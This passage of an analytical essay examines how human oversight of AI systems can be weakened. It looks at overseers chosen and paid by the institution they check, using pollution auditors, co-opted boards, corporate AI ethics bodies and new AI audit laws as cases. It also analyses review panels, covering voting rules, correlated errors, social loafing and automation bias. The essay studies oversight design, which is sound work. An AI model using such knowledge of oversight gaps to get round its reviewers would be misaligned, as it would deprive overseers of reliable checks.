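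The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it does not isolate the effect of no longer letting plants choose their auditors. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, auditors paid from a central pool would still have a reason to please the plants if the plants chose them. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. An institution that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% reduction.

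### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

A company board is more like a standing oversight body than a pollution auditor is, since it meets for years and judges one person's performance. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies between 1996 and 2010. They measured what they call co-option:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

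On average, 47% of directors were co-opted, meaning that they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Boards usually become more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. This link was about two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average. Chief executives with a larger share of co-opted directors also received higher pay, but their pay was not more closely tied to performance.

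Companies normally count directors as independent if they do not work for the company or have other ties to it. By that standard, 69% of directors were independent, but the share of independent directors did little to explain how boards treated their chief executives. Independent directors appointed under the current chief executive were associated with weaker monitoring, and those appointed earlier with stronger monitoring. An oversight body could therefore pass a conflict-of-interest check and still be too close to the person who appointed its members.

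This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned directors at random. A chief executive who is hard to dismiss for some other reason will also stay long enough to appoint many directors. Coles and colleagues adjusted for time in office and for lasting differences between companies. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short appointed new independent directors, so co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's performance. The results mostly held up.

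Another weakness is that the researchers could not observe dismissals directly. They counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed, so their count must include some who left by choice.

*The bright side of co-opted boards* finds that friendly boards can promote innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. This is compatible with weaker monitoring and may even result from it. Shareholders might accept weaker monitoring in return for more innovation, but people whose benefits depend on an AI-assisted decision have less reason to.

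### Google's council and Axon's board

Google and Axon each created an outside ethics body and later lost it. Both bodies advised on products and policies, not individual decisions, so these cases are only indirect evidence about people who review an AI system's proposals.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members it had chosen, on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company said that the council could not work as intended in the circumstances and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

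Google closed the council within ten days because of a dispute over its membership, before the council had a chance to make any criticism. A company with that power could also close a body after an unwelcome report.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools.

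Nine members of the board resigned a few days later. They said they had pleaded with the company before the announcement to pull back. Smith, who had by then paused the project, said he had meant to start a public discussion and regretted that the members had left before he could address their questions.

Axon chose the board's members, but they were still willing to object to its plans. The board's mandate was weak because Axon could proceed despite the board's objection. Resigning publicly was probably the members' most powerful response, but they could do it only once, and it left the company with fewer critics who had inside knowledge of its plans.

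### Who picks the AI auditor

Lawmakers have started to require outside audits of AI developers. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes further than similar laws in California and New York by making large developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits are annual and cover developers that build the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

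The developer hires its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalties alone may not deter a developer from seeking out a lenient auditor, even if doing so broke the law.

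LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes other safeguards in the Illinois bill, which sets requirements for access, reporting, retention and publication of audit results. Publication could help if outside researchers can compare audits and notice an audit firm that never finds problems. Checking an audit would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney's emissions. Two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer has properly assessed a catastrophic risk, so a lenient auditor can present leniency as a difference of opinion.

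Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI, which will presumably need an auditor under the law, endorsed the bill. A developer that already pays for outside testing may want its rivals to bear the same cost, so the endorsement is not good evidence that the law is weak.

California is regulating AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 covers how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The local broadcaster KION says the bills are meant to keep AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. A March 2026 draft of AB 1405 in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* makes the Government Operations Agency responsible.

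Under a June 2026 version of AB 1405, as CalMatters summarises it, auditors could not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. They also could not conduct an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The bill would protect whistleblowers at audit firms, and auditors who broke the rules could lose their place on the registry.

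These rules would address some obvious conflicts, but an auditor who hopes for the same contract next year also has a financial interest in pleasing the client. The state probably won't read the ban to cover that interest, because doing so would disqualify almost any auditor whom a company could rehire. Gujarat's certification system also let the regulator remove dishonest auditors, but auditors still falsified readings. A registry would be more useful if the state also assigned auditors from it at random.

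On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The wording of the Associated Press headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), suggests that each company will pick its own auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could also drop an auditor it disliked without breaking the law.

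Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Because the pledges are their own, the companies presumably decide whom to admit and for how long. Embedded evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they could also become friendly with the staff whose work they evaluate. If the company can end the arrangement, they also have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

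All four arrangements call for outside examiners, but the companies appear to choose the examiner in each. The word "independent" in a law or pledge therefore means little unless it is clear who selects and pays the examiner, and who can end the contract.

### Laux's six principles

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes six principles for designing human oversight on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives. He calls this approach institutionalised distrust and borrows it from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government more safely when its constitution guards against officials who may abuse their power, and he argues that oversight of AI can earn trust in the same way. His principles are meant mainly for public institutions but can also apply to companies.

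| Principle | What it involves | How it limits the appointing party |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and evidence that the oversight works | Tests can expose a weak body |
| Periodical mandates | Fixed terms or rotation for auditors | Overseers depend less on one client |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | One agreeable member is not enough |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies check one another | No single body has the last word |
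| Justiciability and accountability | Appeals, complaints and possibly liability | People outside the institution can challenge a decision |
| Transparency | Publishing how oversight works and how well it performs | Ignoring or closing a body becomes more embarrassing |

In the table, "competence" means an institution's powers, not its skill. The third column applies the principles to the pressures an appointing party can exert, and each principle has gaps.

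Rotation can stop an auditor from depending on a single client for renewal, but it may not reduce their dependence on clients in general. Gujarat already rotated its auditors. When an auditor's three years at one plant ended, the auditor needed other clients, and a reputation for leniency would have helped to attract them. Laux also warns that frequent changes may leave auditors with too little experience of the systems they examine.

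Deciding as a group helps little if one person picks all the members. Even a group with varied opinions needs the power to act on its vote, which Axon's board lacked.

Laux suggests that several technically capable oversight bodies could check one another, perhaps in a competitive market. In Gujarat, many plants wanted a cheap report that kept them out of trouble, so auditors competed on price and apparently on leniency. Competition would improve scrutiny only if the buyer wanted to know about problems. A regulator or an insurer might, but a company about to launch a product would often prefer a report that found none.

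Justification comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, where repeating the auditors' readings tested the oversight itself. On a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux described an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm that the overseer has received instructions. He said the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions work, and acknowledged that this is slow and expensive. The result would be more believable if someone other than the employer ran the test.

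Transparency and the right to appeal help protect an oversight board from being dissolved. If a city has to publish its board's objections and its own replies, closing the board will attract attention. Neither measure protects people who never learn that an AI system affected them.

None of Laux's six principles directly takes the choice of overseers away from the appointing party, and this is their largest gap. A hospital could publish its reasons for using diagnostic software, give its oversight board fixed terms, and let patients appeal, yet still appoint only people who favor the software. The principles would make the resulting bias easier to discover, but a rule about who appoints the board would prevent it more directly.

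### Independence against access

A serious argument for letting institutions choose their own overseers is that outsiders often depend on the institution to show them what matters. In Gujarat, plants knew when auditors would visit and could have run their filters only on those days. Similarly, an AI developer could give an auditor a week with a well-prepared version of a model, while an employee would know about the problems engineers had complained about for months.

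Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that build them or might like to. If only three firms could do the work, assigning one at random would offer limited protection, since each might soon want a consulting contract from the same developer. Less experienced auditors would avoid this conflict but might miss more problems.

The third difficulty is influence, because a company may listen to advisers it has chosen and treat a regulator's appointees as opponents. Axon, for example, did accept its board's advice on face recognition. A chief executive may also tell a friendly board about a problem that they would hide from a hostile one, though the friendly board may be less willing to act on it.

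These are good arguments for access and expertise, but weaker ones for letting the institution control who gets the job. A law can give auditors access regardless of who selected them, as the Illinois requirements might. In Gujarat, the technical staff who repeated the readings were experienced with pollution samples, and their colleges never audited the plants in the study. An overseer's influence is harder to secure by law, though requiring the institution to answer objections in writing would help.

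An institution can also have insiders who know the system well do most of the checking, while outsiders whom it neither picks nor pays recheck a random sample. In a hospital network, radiologists from one hospital could recheck AI-assisted scans from another, with a central office choosing the scans and paying the reviewing radiologists for their time. The insiders would still have an employer to please, but they would know that an outsider might recheck their work.

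Outside checks cost money, and the fee in the Gujarat experiment was almost twice what plants normally reported paying, not counting the repeat visits. A small institution that cannot afford them could at least stop the manager responsible for an AI system from deciding whether the system's overseers keep their jobs. Another department could decide instead, based on how the overseers perform on seeded errors and blind second reviews. The manager could still complain about an overseer who objected too often, but would have to persuade someone with less to gain from the overseer's removal.

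## Panels of several reviewers

An institution that worries about lenient reviewers can assign several people to each decision, which is why Laux lists collective decisions among his principles. Extra reviewers help only if they don't all miss the same errors and each still checks carefully when others are checking. Even then, the benefit depends heavily on the voting rule.

### Majority votes and blocking rights

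This example uses invented numbers for two kinds of reviewer. A favourable reviewer catches 50% of wrong proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, while a sceptic catches 70% and wrongly rejects 15%. We assume for now that reviewers judge independently, so one reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because another has missed it. A panel of three can reject a proposal by majority vote or let any one member block it.

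| | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable reviewer | 50% | 5% |
| One sceptic | 70% | 15% |
| Three favourable, majority | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three favourable, any one can block | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| Two favourable and one sceptic, majority | 60% | 1.7% |
| Two favourable and one sceptic, any one can block | 92.5% | 23.3% |

Under the blocking rule, an error gets past three favourable reviewers only if all three miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. Under majority rule, at least two must catch it, which happens half the time, so the panel catches no more errors than one member would alone. Majority rule does avoid most needless overrides, because two reviewers seldom make the same unlikely mistake about the same proposal.

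Majority voting exaggerates whatever the members usually do. Three reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would catch 78% by majority, but three who each catch 30% would catch only 22%. An institution that adds weak reviewers and decides by majority may therefore miss more errors than it did with one reviewer.

The voting rule also changes how much a sceptic contributes. Suppose a panel of three favourable reviewers sees 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. If a sceptic replaces one member, the panel catches ten more errors under majority voting and makes about nine more needless overrides. Under the blocking rule, it catches five more errors and makes about 81 more needless overrides. This is because the favourable members can already block most of the errors that the sceptic would catch, and all of the sceptic's mistaken objections take effect, whereas under majority voting a colleague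 has to agree first.

Letting any member of the mixed panel block, instead of requiring a majority, would catch about 33 more errors and add about 195 needless overrides. This change is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about six times as much harm as a needless override.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

These figures overstate the benefit of extra reviewers, because real reviewers often miss the same errors. Some errors are hard for almost everyone to spot. For example, the crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most digit errors but missed most errors that they could only have detected by knowing the accounting rules.

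Suppose that half of all errors are easy and each favourable reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches 50% overall. If any one reviewer can block a decision, three together would catch nearly all the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones. Their combined rate falls from 87.5% to about 64%.

Shared attitudes increase the overlap in what reviewers pay attention to. Three people who trust an AI system may all skim the proposals it marks as highly confident. The AI's proposal can also increase the overlap among people who have little in common. Three doctors who would have started with different parts of a scan may all look first where the AI has drawn a box.

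For panels that average numerical judgments, such as essay scores, a formula gives the size of the loss. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, then n members are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each member's errors have variance σ², the average of n correlated scores has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, while the average of m independent scores has variance σ² ÷ m. The effective number is the m that makes the two equal.

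Five scorers with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 independent scorers. Twenty count as 1.9, and adding more can never raise the figure above two. A school authority with five such scorers would gain more from adding one who makes different mistakes than from hiring fifteen more like them.

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If an engine's harsh scores lead every scorer to mark every essay one point lower, the average will also be one point lower.

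### Two people watching one machine

People may also check less carefully because somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Most of the evidence on it in automated settings comes from students at simulated control panels, so it is only a rough guide to groups of professional reviewers.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond when it passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a danger zone. An automated aid told them when to respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges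 were always right.

On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. A crew would have followed fewer than two of the six wrong instructions if its two members had each independently followed 54% of them and either member could have stopped the response.

Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

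The crews differed from panels in that one student, the pilot, made all the responses. The co-pilot helped watch the screen but also had to do multiplication problems. A co-pilot who spotted an error had to get the pilot to act on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a busy assistant, but weaker evidence against giving two people separate votes.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured how many of an automated system's diagnoses each person checked. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their tasks was to compare the diagnoses with the raw data. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses. Those who believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the team's result would count, fully checked an average of 85.

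Together, the members of a pair covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone. They did about 50% more checking than one person and covered 11% more diagnoses. If both had kept up the solo rate and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest advantage for pairs. The automation never failed, so the study measured checks and not the errors they would have caught.

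In a later study, Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined total was no better than one person's. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs had an advantage over one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced social loafing.

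An institution that adds a second reviewer should therefore score each person separately, for instance on seeded errors, and be wary of adding many more. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan, who assumed that loafing cuts each person's reliability by about 15% with every addition to a crew. Two or three people would still be more reliable than one, but a large enough crew would be less reliable.

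### Checking after somebody else

In many institutions, a second reviewer countersigns the first one's decision. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on this arrangement by Cymek and Manzey. When the second checker learned that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less over time, and missed more of the defects that got past the first than someone checking alone.

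Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then tested people checking after a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but in the last quarter it left five defects unmarked. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

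Both groups uncovered about the same share of each image and took about the same time. The students who followed the robot apparently looked at some of the defects without noticing them. An employer who logged their review times and mouse movements would have seen nothing wrong. The groups differed by only about one defect found, in a small sample, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, a second reviewer may add little even when they open every file and spend a reasonable time on it.

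### Teams with AI advice

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI agents to advise it. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer to each question before seeing the agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have been right 59% of the time. Teams rarely abandoned a correct answer for an agent's wrong one (1.7% of the time) and rarely kept a wrong answer when an agent had the right one (3.9%).

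Teams did much worse when an agent repeated their own mistake. If one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time. Agreement is usually good evidence, but much weaker evidence when the sources tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer on an ordinary panel faces the same difficulty when two colleagues agree with the AI's proposal, since both may have got their opinion from it.

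Gor and colleagues did not compare teams with single players, so the tournament does not show whether the discussion helped. The question writers also aimed for questions where people and AI had different weaknesses. Real reviewers and the AI they check may share more weaknesses.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams, most with three members. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for mistakes in its code or data. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the analysis to ChatGPT without reading the paper themselves.

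| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as the teams without AI (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their speed in the trial did not differ significantly from that of the teams without AI.

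Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have shifted part of the responsibility to the AI, much as people do with a human partner. Alternatively, teammates who consulted the same chatbot may have looked for errors in the same places. The trial tested neither explanation. It used models from 2024, so its figures for the AI-led teams are weak evidence of what current systems can do alone. The drop in major errors found by the assisted teams is more worrying, because a better assistant could make people even more willing to leave the checking to it.

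### The two-person rule in the AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second person for remote biometric identification, where a system identifies someone without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of comparing a person in a CCTV image with pictures indexed from the internet. Its guidance excludes a stadium entrance camera that people have to step in front of.

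According to the text reproduced by the compliance company Blue Note Logic, a deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Since both must confirm the match, either can block it. If each independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch 75%. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject nearly 10%.

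If the second person just agrees with the first, the pair catches 50% and the rule adds only a second signature. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on the word "separately", but the provision does not say how separate the two checks must be. A police force might show the second officer a screen where the first officer has already ticked "confirmed". The protection would be much stronger if the second officer couldn't see the first one's verdict and didn't know whether there had been one.

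Even then, the two officers' mistakes would overlap. When software that searches millions of faces for the closest match is wrong, it often returns somebody who looks very like the person in the image, so both officers face the same difficult comparison. Giving one of them different evidence, such as records of where the suspected person was at the time, might catch more false matches than having both compare the same photographs.

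The rule also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest, so the exemption could remove the second check from some of the people who need it most.

### Keeping judgments separate

Recording each member's verdict before any discussion is probably the best first step for a panel. It takes little effort, stops members from copying the first speaker, and gives the institution the individual records it needs to discourage loafing. It matters especially where members differ in rank. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper, points out that too little of the theory of human oversight deals with the hierarchical teams that often make decisions in public services. A junior social worker who has already recorded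 an objection would find it harder to drop it quietly when a manager disagrees.

Separate verdicts do not protect members from a misleading AI proposal they have all seen. The panel could hide the proposal until everyone has decided, though deciding first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. It could instead hide the proposal from only one member, so that the others could still use the AI's information and the panel would have one judgment that the AI had not influenced.

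A panel can also appoint a critic to argue against each proposal. This guarantees that somebody looks for faults, but colleagues may discount objections from a person whose job is to object. A critic who thinks the AI is nearly always right may also raise weak objections just to fill the role. Rotating the role would at least spread its unpopularity among the members. An assigned critic seems a poor substitute for a member who has real doubts, but may be the only option if an institution has no such member.

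Giving a minority the right to block a proposal prevents the majority from outvoting those doubts. It also leads to many needless overrides in the voting example, which a panel can reduce by referring a proposal to another reviewer when only one member objects, instead of rejecting it. Of the mixed panel's 1,000 proposals, about 302 would draw at least one objection, including 92 or 93 of the 100 wrong ones. An outright block would therefore reject about 210 correct proposals. If a fourth reviewer examined all 302 and got 80% right, the panel would reject 74 wrong proposals and 42 correct ones, compared with 60 and 15 by majority vote.

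The fourth reviewer would have to review nearly a third of the cases, and disputed cases are often the hardest, so 80% may be too optimistic. The institution also has to choose this person carefully, because the minority's right to refer cases may have little effect if referrals go to the manager who bought the AI system.

### Diversity of attitude and background

An institution that wants panel members to make different mistakes might recruit people of different ages, sexes and nationalities, which is easier than finding people with different attitudes to AI. But the members of such a panel may still agree about AI, especially if they all work for the team that built the system. Three women of the same age and profession could also disagree strongly about it.

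Demographic diversity can help offset bias for or against the people affected by a decision. The Italian and German professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, so some of these preferences might cancel out on a panel drawn from both countries. Adding an AI sceptic to an all-Italian panel would not offset them. A hiring panel may therefore need diversity in both demographics and attitudes to AI, while a panel that checks figures in emissions tables has less need for demographic diversity.

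Neither kind guarantees that members will catch different errors, but an institution can measure how much their misses overlap by giving them the same seeded errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about nine of the same errors. If they share 27, the second reviewer adds only three catches, however different the two appear. The institution could then pair each of them with someone whose misses overlap less, even if that person's overall score is slightly lower.
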